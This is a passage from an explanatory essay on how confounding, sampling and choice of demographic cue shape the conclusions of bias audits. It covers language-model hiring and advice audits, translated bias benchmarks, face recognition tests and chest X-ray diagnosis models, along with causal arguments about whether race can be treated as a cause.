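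*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of names from three sources. Each list had 50 names per race and gender group, and the lists barely overlapped. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 and two smaller models for medical, salary and legal advice and measured how adding a name changed the answers. The changes correlated at about 0.99 across the three lists.

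This correlation is weak evidence that different long lists give similar results about race, because the changes produced by Black and white names were also correlated at about 0.99. It mostly reflects what happens when a prompt includes any name. The average differences between Black and white names were mostly close to zero.

The type of cue mattered more. Tonneau and colleagues also signalled race through dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured.

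### Hiring audits with many names

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used the largest pool of names, in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each combination of race and gender had between 670 and 1,452 different full names, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés, so the quirks of individual names should have had little effect.

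Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men. But the men's and women's versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman.

Keita and colleagues separated the effects of identity and wording in a further test with four models and 300 résumés. When both versions had the same descriptions, the man's name, title and pronouns detectably raised the estimate in only four of eight combinations. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Stereotypically male wording raised the estimate in all eight. An audit that changed identity and wording together would have made the whole gap look like an effect of gender.

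The audit used a different sentence about affiliations for each racial group, and the Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions also mentioned a language. Employers might value some of these activities or skills, so a difference between racial groups could partly reflect what the sentence said rather than race.

An audit that changed only names found very small average differences. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, used 40 first names for each of eight groups and had four models from 2024 write nearly a million résumé summaries. Average length differed between groups by less than one token, and average sentiment by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of the variation was in unusual cases and in the sentence that assessed how well the applicant suited the job.

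Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on 24,024 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, recommended white applicants for an interview 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference.

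The confidence intervals account for several pairs of applications to the same job, but not for several applications under the same name, so the smallest gaps are less certain than they appear. However, every model received names from the same published lists, so the change between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models cannot come from different names.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, allowed for variation between names when they tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between a minority group and white applicants was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.092. They used only five names per race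 and gender group, so they could say less about individual names than an audit with hundreds of names could.

Their study also produced a clear example of stratification. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points. But the test used a different subset of applications for each group. Even with the original wording, the Black applicants in it averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for the comparison group. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to −0.01. Their main audit had avoided this problem by pairing every application with every name, but the subset did not keep all of those pairs.

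### Translated tests of bias

A translated question can be harder than the original, or refer to a stereotype that speakers of the other language do not share. A model may also be worse at answering questions in that language. Any of these could make the model look more or less biased.

*MBBQ* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) dealt with these problems in a comparison of English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. It started with BBQ, an English test in which each question presents two people and asks which of them fits a description. In half the questions, the text does not contain the answer, so the model should say it cannot tell. In the other half, extra information makes clear the answer, which sometimes agrees with the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it.

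The researchers first removed questions about race, religion and nationality, because those stereotypes differ too much between countries. Native speakers then checked the rest, and the researchers kept only stereotypes that speakers of all four languages hold, which reduced 325 question templates to 98. Native speakers also corrected the machine translations. This makes the comparison fairer but limits it to fewer stereotypes, much as matching in genetics gives a fairer comparison of fewer people, and it cannot detect a bias that exists in only one of the cultures.

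Every question also has a control version to measure ability separately from bias. It replaces the members of stereotyped groups with two popular first names of the same gender, so a question about a grandfather and his grandson would become one about two men with ordinary names. If a model fails the control version, the problem is the task or the language rather than the stereotype.

Most models did best in English and worst in Turkish. Falcon, the weakest, gave a recognizable answer to 88% of the English questions but only 0.3% of the Turkish ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues excluded it and another weak model from the bias comparison. For each remaining model, they used only templates on which it did better than chance in every language when the text contained the answer.

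For questions without enough information, the bias score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{stereotypical answers} - \text{counter-stereotypical answers}}{\text{all such questions}}$$

A model that always says it cannot tell scores 0, but so does one that picks between the two people at random. Because only wrong answers can be biased, it helps to divide the score by the share of answers that are wrong. This gives a measure of how strongly the model's mistakes lean towards the stereotype, from 0 for no lean to 1 if every mistake is stereotypical. The results for two of the models show the difference:

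| | English | Dutch | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral:** correct answers | 80% | 73% | 76% | 63% |
| Bias score | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Lean of wrong answers | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| **Zephyr:** correct answers | 50% | 25% | 42% | 40% |
| Bias score | 0.085 | 0.123 | 0.130 | 0.040 |
| Lean of wrong answers | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Zephyr's bias score is about 45% higher in Dutch than in English because it more often fails to choose the "cannot tell" answer. Its mistakes lean towards the stereotype to about the same degree in both languages. In Spanish, the mistakes of both Zephyr and Mistral lean more strongly towards the stereotype than in English, so lower accuracy does not explain the whole difference. The bias scores differed significantly between languages for Zephyr but not for Mistral.

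The low Turkish figures are harder to interpret. When the text contained the answer, Zephyr got only 42% of the Turkish questions right, compared with 33% for guessing. A model with poor Turkish may answer almost at random, which makes it look unbiased. Poor ability can therefore raise a bias score by producing more mistakes, or lower it by making those mistakes random. Dividing by the error rate corrects only for the number of mistakes.

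These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores mainly illustrate the method. GPT-3.5, the most accurate model on the control questions, had no significant bias in any language when the text contained the answer. When the text did not contain the answer, it still had a small but significant bias in Turkish (0.017).

### A user's country and the origin of the questions

An audit can compare countries by changing the country in an otherwise identical prompt, which measures how a model responds to the label. It can also compare questions written by people in different countries, but the result then also includes any differences in what people ask about, how they write and how hard their questions are.

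Changing the label is the cleaner comparison, but a different answer is not always evidence of bias. Tonneau and colleagues included the user's location in their legal questions because it determines which law applies. For example, whether an employer must pay overtime may depend on where the employee works. To compare races fairly, they paired names from every group with the same questions and locations.

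A country can also be confounded with a name. If every founder with a French name in an audit had studied in France, the auditor could not tell whether a model was responding to the name or the university. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how models judge a start-up pitch, avoids this by pairing every name with universities in three countries. Names from each of six origins appear equally often with each country, so a preference for universities in one country cannot create a gap between origins.

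The audit sends 5,400 requests to a model in each run but uses only three names per gender and origin, so a gap between two origins depends on six names from each. ChatGPT generated the names, and the researchers did not check which origins people or other models associate with them. The country may also affect the results through the reputation of its universities, and changing the name does not remove that effect.

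When people in different regions write the questions, a difference in topics can create a gap in accuracy, just as a difference in data sources can. A model that is better at programming than at law will appear less accurate for a region that asks more legal questions. Comparing the regions within each topic would remove this part of the gap if both regions supplied questions on the same topics and of similar difficulty.

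Work by Tonneau and colleagues suggests that topic can matter. They placed earlier, real conversations by Black and white Americans before a new question. One of these conversations was about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power. In one of their two datasets, the people being compared had started from the same opening question, which kept the topic similar. In the other, the researchers grouped the conversations artificially.

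The models identified Black participants as Black from their conversations less than 2% of the time. So if an earlier conversation changed the advice, the reason was probably its content or style rather than a guess about race. Tonneau and colleagues also cite later research that found that topic was an important predictor of the advice. But all their own participants lived in the United States, and neither their audit nor *Auditing a Moving Target* measures how much of a gap between regions would remain after matching on topic.

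## Have face and medical image audits been affected by where the images came from?

Country can be confounded with group in pictures as well as in text. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Two existing collections of test photographs were 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built a new one from photographs of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The systems got the gender wrong for 21% to 35% of the darker-skinned women but for less than 1% of the lighter-skinned men.

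Using politicians from African and Nordic parliaments gave Buolamwini and Gebru a more even mix of skin types, but most of the darker-skinned people came from the African parliaments and most of the lighter-skinned people from the Nordic ones. The gap in error rates could therefore reflect other differences between the parliaments, such as cameras, lighting, hairstyles or the politicians' ages. As a partial check, they looked at the South African politicians alone, and darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates. Differences between countries cannot explain a gap within one parliament, but the check doesn't separate skin tone from hair, make-up or face shape.

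*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) describes an experiment that varied such features separately. The researchers generated grids of artificial faces in which, for example, skin tone changed in one direction and hair length in the other. People judged every face, and the researchers compared these judgements with the output of two gender classifiers. An analysis of ordinary photographs had suggested that the classifiers were biased by gender and skin colour, but the experiment found biases related to gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

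Hair length could create a false effect of skin tone if classifiers tend to mistake women with short hair for men and the darker-skinned women in a test set have shorter hair on average. But the experiment tested research classifiers rather than the commercial products in *Gender Shades*, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the 2018 gap came from hair.

In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) consider most well-known evaluations of this kind exploratory. They argue that to confirm a disparity, auditors have to account for every demographic, environmental and behavioural factor that affects performance, which is rarely feasible. Follow-up work found that *Gender Shades* nevertheless prompted the three companies it audited to address the disparities, so its error rates describe their systems at the time of the audit.

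### Photograph quality and the time between photographs

Face recognition systems, unlike gender classifiers, decide whether two photographs show the same person. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs from four government sources. Only the police mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs, they used country of birth as a proxy for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

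A false negative occurs when an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person. In the mugshots, false negatives were more common for Asian and American Indian people than for white and African American people. In photographs taken at border crossings, they were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. An auditor who used only the mugshots could have reached a different conclusion about which groups the algorithms served worst than one who used only the border photographs.

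Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality. Police took the mugshots with a standardized setup meant to produce good pictures of people of all races, while border officers had less time and less control over the surroundings. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page gives two examples of how poor photography can create a demographic gap. Bad lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people will photograph them from an unusual angle.

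The higher false negative rate for Asian people in the mugshots may also reflect longer gaps between photographs of the same person. Faces change with age, so algorithms miss more matches when the pictures were taken many years apart. If the gaps were longer on average for Asian people, their false negative rate would be higher even if the algorithms were equally accurate for everyone at any given gap. Comparing only pairs with similar gaps would show whether time explains the difference.

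Neither explanation accounts well for false positives, in which an algorithm matches photographs of two different people. Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, whereas false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common for East Asian people and for people from West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans.

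However, a number of algorithms developed in China rarely produced false positives for East Asian faces. Since all the algorithms received the same photographs, the photographs alone cannot explain why the gap reversed. NIST mentions a possible cause, which is that developers trained their algorithms on too few faces from some groups.

### Comparing similar and dissimilar strangers

Testers measure how often face recognition algorithms make false matches by comparing photographs of different people, and the result depends on which people they pair. An algorithm can tell a young Nigerian man from an elderly Polish woman without being good at recognizing individuals. If a test includes many such pairs, false matches will look rarer than they are among people of the same sex, age and ancestry.

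O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2011), in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, measured this effect with a combination of three of the best algorithms from a 2006 competition. An algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold so that 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers would produce a false match, then counted how many true matches the algorithm found. They kept the true matches the same and changed only the strangers:

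| Strangers compared | True matches found, moderately difficult photographs | True matches found, difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Any two people | 79% | 15% |
| Same sex | 74% | 12% |
| Same race | 74% | 11% |
| Same sex and race | 69% | 8% |

Similar strangers produce higher scores, so the threshold must rise to keep false matches at 1 in 1,000, and more true matches then fall below it. The same pattern appeared in a second set of photographs with a different demographic mix. In the 2012 journal version, Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues also tested strangers chosen for their resemblance to the person in question.

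The choice of which strangers each person is compared with can reverse a gap between groups. Suppose an algorithm falsely matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers within a majority group and 5 in 10,000 within a minority group, but never matches people from different groups. The majority supplies 90% of the photographs and the minority 10%. If the tester compares everyone with strangers drawn at random from all the photographs, the false match rate will be 0.9 in 10,000 for the majority and 0.5 in 10,000 for the minority. The algorithm then looks more accurate for the minority, even though it falsely matches strangers within that group five times as often.

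NIST avoids this problem when it tests pairs of photographs by comparing only strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

### Uneven numbers of people in a database

Many systems search a whole database for a face, which gives a false match more chances to occur. People from a group with many entries in the database are then more likely to be mistaken for someone else. The effect appears in NIST's latest published demographic tests, described in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated in December 2025).

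In these tests, algorithms search a database of about 350,000 people for someone who is not in it. The gap between groups depends heavily on the algorithm. In one of NIST's examples, false matches are about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as common for West African women as for Eastern European women. In another, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

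But these gaps also depend on how many women from each region are in the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. If false matches nearly always involve two women from the same region, an East Asian woman has about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as an Eastern European woman. Dividing by 3.4 reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. A West African woman has only about 0.4 times as many chances as an Eastern European woman, so the same correction raises the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold.

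These corrections are rough, partly because not every algorithm searches a database by comparing one pair of faces at a time. NIST warns that the rates do not carry over to other databases. For its 2019 report, NIST also searched databases that contained two groups in equal proportions, to remove the effect of imbalance.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Another complication with medical images is that researchers often have to rely on a doctor's report to know whether an X-ray shows disease, whereas a photograph's owner usually knows who is in it.

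Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and together, totalling 707,626 images. The models predicted whether an X-ray was labelled "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of X-rays with signs of disease that a model labelled "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, this rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes.

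The models also wrongly reported disease less often in the groups where they missed it more often. Random errors would probably have made both kinds of mistake more common in those groups, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively labeling underserved patients as healthy.

Their own results differed between hospitals, though. In a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), men and people over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and the test set contained very few usable X-rays of people over 80. Only MIMIC-CXR had data on race, and only for patients admitted to intensive care.

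*Nature Medicine* published two critical comments on the study in 2022. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues objected to how the study handled confounding. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker listed three things that could differ between groups in the data: the patients' characteristics, how common each disease was, and how accurately doctors had diagnosed it.

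In CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital, the share of X-rays labelled "no finding" differed greatly by age. Among women over 40, it was 7% for white patients and 9% for Asian and Black patients. Among women under 40, it was 15% for white patients, 14% for Asian patients and 21% for Black patients. The models used one threshold for everybody. If younger people's X-rays generally look healthier, a single threshold will miss more disease in young patients and raise fewer false alarms, which is the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found.

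The underdiagnosis rate counts only people who have a disease, so, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues pointed out, it does not directly depend on how common disease is. But it can depend on which diseases those people have, and these can differ between groups. In their study, missed cases were less likely than others to involve pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. We can calculate from later published counts for MIMIC-CXR that effusion appeared in 38% of white patients' X-rays with a finding but only 27% of Black patients'. A model that detects effusions more reliably than other diseases would miss more disease in Black patients even if it detected every disease equally well in both groups.

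Incorrect diagnoses are a harder problem. Suppose doctors missed disease in 20 of 100 ill patients from one group, so the data label those 20 as healthy. A model that learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes could match every label and look perfect, while a model that detected disease in all 100 would appear to make 20 errors. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test data, so any such bias would be in both. Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that the study could not separate bias in the models from bias in the data.

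This argument casts doubt on the size of the reported gaps but cannot fully explain them. The better model's 20 apparent errors would count as false alarms, but the underserved groups in the study generally had more missed disease and fewer false alarms. Labels biased in this way would be more likely to hide underdiagnosis than to create it.

The labels had other weaknesses. Software had extracted them from doctors' written reports, and its "no finding" labels had an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of only 0.76 out of 1 when compared with radiologists' own labels.

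According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a short article in the trade magazine *The Pathologist*, the original researchers agreed with several of these points in their reply, including those about disease rates, biased training data and the labelling software. But they maintained that the datasets were biased and developers had to address this before using such models in clinics. They had also argued in the original study that a higher rate of missed disease harms a group whatever its cause.

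### Balancing age, race and disease

The critics followed up with a test. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained similar models on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and first measured their errors on the original test sets. They then resampled those sets, drawing some X-rays repeatedly and leaving others out, until the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and rates of disease. This is the audit equivalent of matching cases and controls on ancestry. The table shows the underdiagnosis rate before and after:

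| Patients | CheXpert, original | CheXpert, balanced | MIMIC-CXR, original | MIMIC-CXR, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Asian | 20% | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| Black | 23% | 20% | 25% | 21% |

The gap between Black and white patients disappeared in CheXpert and fell from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. So most of the racial gap in these models came from differences in age and disease between the groups.

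In a second experiment, Glocker and colleagues tested each model on the other hospital's X-rays, and the rates for Black patients stayed at 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. The gap again seemed to depend on the test set rather than the training data. But both models may have learned the same bias, since both collections come from American hospitals and take their labels from reports.

The balanced results are also less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for Black patients in CheXpert narrowed from 21–24% to 19–20%, but the test set contained only 879 Black patients, and drawing the same X-rays repeatedly added no new ones. Treating the copies as new evidence overstates precision, just as treating relatives as unrelated people does in a genetic study.

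Balancing the test set did not remove the gap between Black and white patients for pleural effusion. In CheXpert, the model missed 29% of effusions in Black patients and 23% in white patients on the original test set, and 28% and 22% on the balanced one. In MIMIC-CXR, the gap was 5 percentage points both before and after balancing.

In one hospital's dataset, MIMIC-CXR, the model also raised fewer false alarms about effusion for Black patients, and it distinguished X-rays with effusion from those without it about as well as for white patients. A lower threshold for Black patients would therefore have removed most of the gap. In the other hospital's dataset, CheXpert, the model distinguished them slightly less well for Black patients, so changing the threshold would not have fully solved the problem. Glocker and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they suspected that incorrect labels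 contributed to such gaps. Resampling cannot correct labels, so someone would have to examine the X-rays again.

### Newer chest X-ray models

More recent models also show gaps between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on both images and text. In MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20%. Groups with more missed disease again tended to have fewer false alarms, as they would if the model's scores were shifted relative to a single threshold.

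Racial gaps may arise because the models recognize a patient's race from the X-ray and use it as a shortcut. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that disease models' internal representations contain information about age, race and sex, and linked this to unequal performance. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictions depend on this information.

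Researchers measured accuracy on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR as the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a particular finding than to one without it. Across nine models, accuracy differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average. In six of the models, they subtracted the part of the internal representation that a linear formula could predict from whether the patient was Black or white. Accuracy fell by only 0.0015 on average. Removing information about race together with related heart conditions did not narrow the gap either. The gap instead tracked differences between groups in how common each finding was.

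This makes a simple racial shortcut less likely, but it does not rule one out. The subtraction removed only linear information, and a more flexible program could still identify race from the remaining information with a score of 0.91 on the same kind of scale, where guessing scores 0.5. Kim and colleagues also had data from only one hospital. They could not repeat the full analysis elsewhere because no other public collection of chest X-rays includes the necessary records of patients' other illnesses.

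## Is dialect or region a confounder, or part of the group difference?

Glocker and colleagues removed most of the racial gap in missed disease by giving every group a similar mix of ages and diseases. But the groups in the original data did differ in these ways, so a hospital whose patients differ in the same ways would still miss disease more often in Black patients. Whether the adjustment corrects an error or hides a problem depends on what the auditor wants to know.

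Geneticists rarely have to decide whether ancestry is a confounder or part of the effect they want to measure. An allele does not change a person's ancestry, so adjusting for ancestry leaves the allele's effect intact. Dialect is different because people learn it from the community they grow up in. If a speech recogniser makes more errors for Black speakers because many of them speak African American English, dialect is a mediator, a factor through which a cause has its effect, and adjusting for it removes part of that effect. Geneticists would make the same mistake if an allele caused diabetes by making people heavier and they adjusted for weight.

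### Three questions an audit can ask

An auditor may want to know whether a system reacts to group membership itself, whether it serves one group worse in actual use, or why it does so. Each question calls for a different measurement:

| Question | What to measure | What to adjust for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system react to group membership itself? | The change in output when only the signal of group membership changes | Everything except the signal |
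| Does it serve one group worse in actual use? | The gap in error rates among real users | Only differences between the test set and real users |
| Why does it serve one group worse? | The share of that gap due to each factor | The factor under study, such as dialect |

Paired prompts measure the reaction to group membership. If $y(x_i, g)$ is the system's output for text $x_i$ with a signal of group $g$, the quantity is the average over $n$ texts:

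$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y(x_i, B) - y(x_i, A)\,\right]$$

US law uses a similar test for some kinds of discrimination. In a 2020 sex discrimination decision, the Supreme Court wrote that the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

The gap in actual use is

$$\sum_s u_{B,s}\,e_{B,s} - \sum_s u_{A,s}\,e_{A,s}$$

where $u_{A,s}$ and $u_{B,s}$ are the shares of each group's real use that fall in stratum $s$ (a dialect, for example), and $e_{A,s}$ and $e_{B,s}$ are the groups' error rates there. The formula deliberately lets the groups have different shares. To explain the gap, auditors can then split it with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which separates the part due to different shares from the part that remains within strata.

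A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A speech recogniser that receives only audio cannot react to a racial label, but it may still make twice as many errors for Black users.

### Unrepresentative samples and real differences

Suppose a voice assistant gets 10% of words wrong in standard English and 30% wrong in a certain dialect, whoever is speaking. Among its actual users, 10% of group A and 70% of group B speak the dialect. The auditor, however, takes group B's recordings from a project that set out to document the dialect, and 95% of those speakers use it. Three calculations give three different gaps:

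| Comparison | Dialect speakers (A, B) | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set as collected | 10%, 95% | 12% | 29% | 17 points |
| Weighted to match actual users | 10%, 70% | 12% | 24% | 12 points |
| Same share of dialect speakers | 10%, 10% | 12% | 12% | 0 points |

Five of the 17 points come from the way the auditor found speakers, and removing them is like correcting for stratification. The other 12 points are a real burden on group B. The adjusted result of zero correctly shows that dialect explains the whole gap, but an auditor who reported only that figure would make the assistant look as if it worked equally well for both groups, when a member of group B would still have to correct twice as many words.

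The same factor can be an accident of sampling in one audit and a real difference between groups in another. Hardly anyone uses a voice assistant with audio from a cassette recorder, so the Princeville tapes are weak evidence of how well such a product serves its users. But if one group's users own cheaper phones with worse microphones, their extra errors are real, and an auditor who gave everyone the same microphone would miss them.

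Whether region is a confounder also depends on what the audit is meant to measure. Black and white Americans are spread differently across the country, so an audit of how well a national product serves them should use each group's actual regional mix. An audit of whether pronunciation causes errors should compare speakers from the same place. Koenecke and colleagues did neither, because the recordings available to them were of Black speakers from the East and white speakers from California.

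Barocas and colleagues discuss a face recognition system that performs worse for one gender because it handles certain hairstyles badly. They consider it reasonable to attribute the disparity to gender, since the link between gender and hairstyle is not spurious. Also measuring hairstyle would help find the cause. The same reasoning applies to a dialect that many members of a group speak.

Weighting a test set to match real users requires information about those users, which companies may not have. Usage records can also be unrepresentative, because people whose speech a voice assistant often gets wrong may stop using it. The remaining users would then be those it works best for, and the gap would look smaller than it was among everyone who tried the product.

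### How test conditions and selection distort a gap

Auditors can hold a factor such as lighting constant so that it doesn't affect a comparison. Barocas and colleagues warn that this conceals any disparity that appears only under other conditions. For instance, glasses may cause more errors for women than for men, and a test that excludes everyone with glasses would miss this difference. Poor lighting also harms face detection more for people with darker skin.

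Suppose we test a face detector on 1,000 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 1,000 of darker-skinned people, with half of each group's photographs well lit. The detector misses 400 of the 500 faces in the poorly lit photographs of darker-skinned people and finds every other face. A test that used only the well-lit photographs would find no gap, but across all the photographs the detector misses 40% of the darker-skinned faces and none of the lighter-skinned ones.

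The same example shows how selection can create a false gap. After detection, a second program identifies the person, and it is wrong for 2% of well-lit faces and 20% of poorly lit ones in both groups. But an auditor who tests it only on faces that the detector has found will get these results:

| | Faces detected | Wrong identifications | Error rate among detected faces | Failures in the whole process |
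|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned | 1,000 | 110 | 11% | 11% |
| Darker-skinned | 600 | 30 | 5% | 43% |

The identification program appears more than twice as accurate for darker-skinned people, even though it treats both groups alike and the whole process fails darker-skinned people almost four times as often. Lighting and skin tone were unrelated in the original photographs, but both affect detection, so the darker-skinned people who are detected are mostly in well-lit photographs. Statisticians call this collider bias, which arises when researchers select on, or adjust for, something that two other factors both influence. Barocas and colleagues mention the simpler danger that such a test overlooks detection failures, and note that NIST recommends testing every component.

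Holding text constant has the same drawback as holding lighting constant. Most résumé audits change the name but keep the rest of the application in standard English. A model that scores Emily and Lakisha equally on those applications might still score them differently when the cover letter contains dialect. Barocas and colleagues therefore prefer to test a range of values for each factor when an audit has to determine whether a disparity exists, although this requires much more data.

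### Can race be a cause?

To measure a reaction to group membership itself, auditors have to change the group and keep everything else the same. Critics argue that this makes no sense for race or sex, because much of what auditors keep the same is part of what those categories mean.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, illustrate the problem with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap arose because women more often applied to departments with few places per applicant, and it vanished within departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats the choice of department as a mediator, so in his account sex affects admission both directly, through intentional discrimination, and indirectly, through the department a person chooses. To isolate the direct effect,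 researchers imagine sending every applicant to the same department and changing only the sex on the form.

This calculation assumes modularity, the idea that researchers can alter one causal link without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption for sex, arguing that many of the supposed effects of sex are features that make it a social status. If the tendency to enter certain fields is part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, no separate "sex" remains once researchers hold field constant. Kohler-Hausmann had earlier raised a similar objection to treating race as something researchers can change by itself.

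In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) explain the objection with a résumé. If we change an applicant from Black to white but keep the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, the name and degree no longer suggest the same things about the person. On this view, African American English is part of what makes being Black a social category, so an auditor who controls for it removes part of what they set out to study.

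One reply, from Sen and Wasow (2016) in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, is that researchers should treat race as a collection of elements. A summary quoted in Wasow (2015), *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among them. Sen and Wasow recommend two kinds of study. One measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, as auditors do when they change a name. The other uses variation within a group to measure the effect of one element, as Mojarad and Tang did when they compared utterances with and without dialect features among speakers of African American English.

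Both designs give usable estimates of the effects of single elements. But if an element's effect depends on which others are present, the separate effects will not add up to the effect of the whole bundle. For example, a dialect may affect a model's judgement of a job applicant more when the applicant's name also sounds Black.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceived race instead of race itself. The cause then has a definite starting time, when a decision-maker perceives someone's race. An applicant's schooling comes before that moment, so researchers can adjust for it without removing any effect of the perception. An interviewer's opinion of the applicant comes afterwards, and adjusting for it could remove part of the effect. The approach suits audits of a single decision, but it leaves out any earlier discrimination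 that affected the applicant's schooling.

Mossé and colleagues think these replies do not fully answer the objection. They instead treat race as a higher-level description of many lower-level features. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red and we show it a crimson object. The bird pecks because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. Redness is a cause even though nobody can change whether the object is red without also changing its shade. In the same way, race can cause worse treatment even though nobody can change it without changing some of the features that make it up.

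Researchers then have to state which features count as part of race. Suppose a hiring model gives these scores to otherwise identical applications:

| | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Name common among white people | 70 | 60 |
| Name common among Black people | 69 | 59 |

The effect of race is 1 point if only the name counts as part of race, and 11 points if dialect counts too. Both figures come from the same four scores, so we cannot decide which one to call racial discrimination by collecting more data.

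Under this theory, a higher-level cause is a good summary only if the different ways of changing it have roughly the same effect, which audits can check. If the bird pecked at crimson objects but fled from scarlet ones, "red" would be a poor explanation of its behaviour. Tonneau and colleagues found that names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels often led to opposite conclusions about which race a model favoured. By this standard, race had no single effect on those models' answers, and reporting each cue separately describes the results better.

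Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing what to compare requires a moral judgement. This is also the point of a 2020 essay in Phenomenal World that criticises attempts to measure how much of an inequality is due to discrimination. The two sides still disagree about whether a causal model can express that judgement. *Causal agnosticism about race* takes the more cautious position that it is reasonable to suspend judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions for inferring causation.

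Auditors can do much of their work without settling the dispute. If changing a name lowered a score by 1 point, that finding is true whether or not we call it an effect of race. Auditors can also compare error rates among actual users without assuming that race is a cause. In their causal diagrams, Pfohl and colleagues assume that unobserved factors affecting people's characteristics or outcomes differ between groups. They do not treat group membership as a direct cause of either. The dispute matters most when someone says that a gap is "only" due to dialect, since this assumes that dialect is separate from the group.

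### New York City's audits of hiring tools

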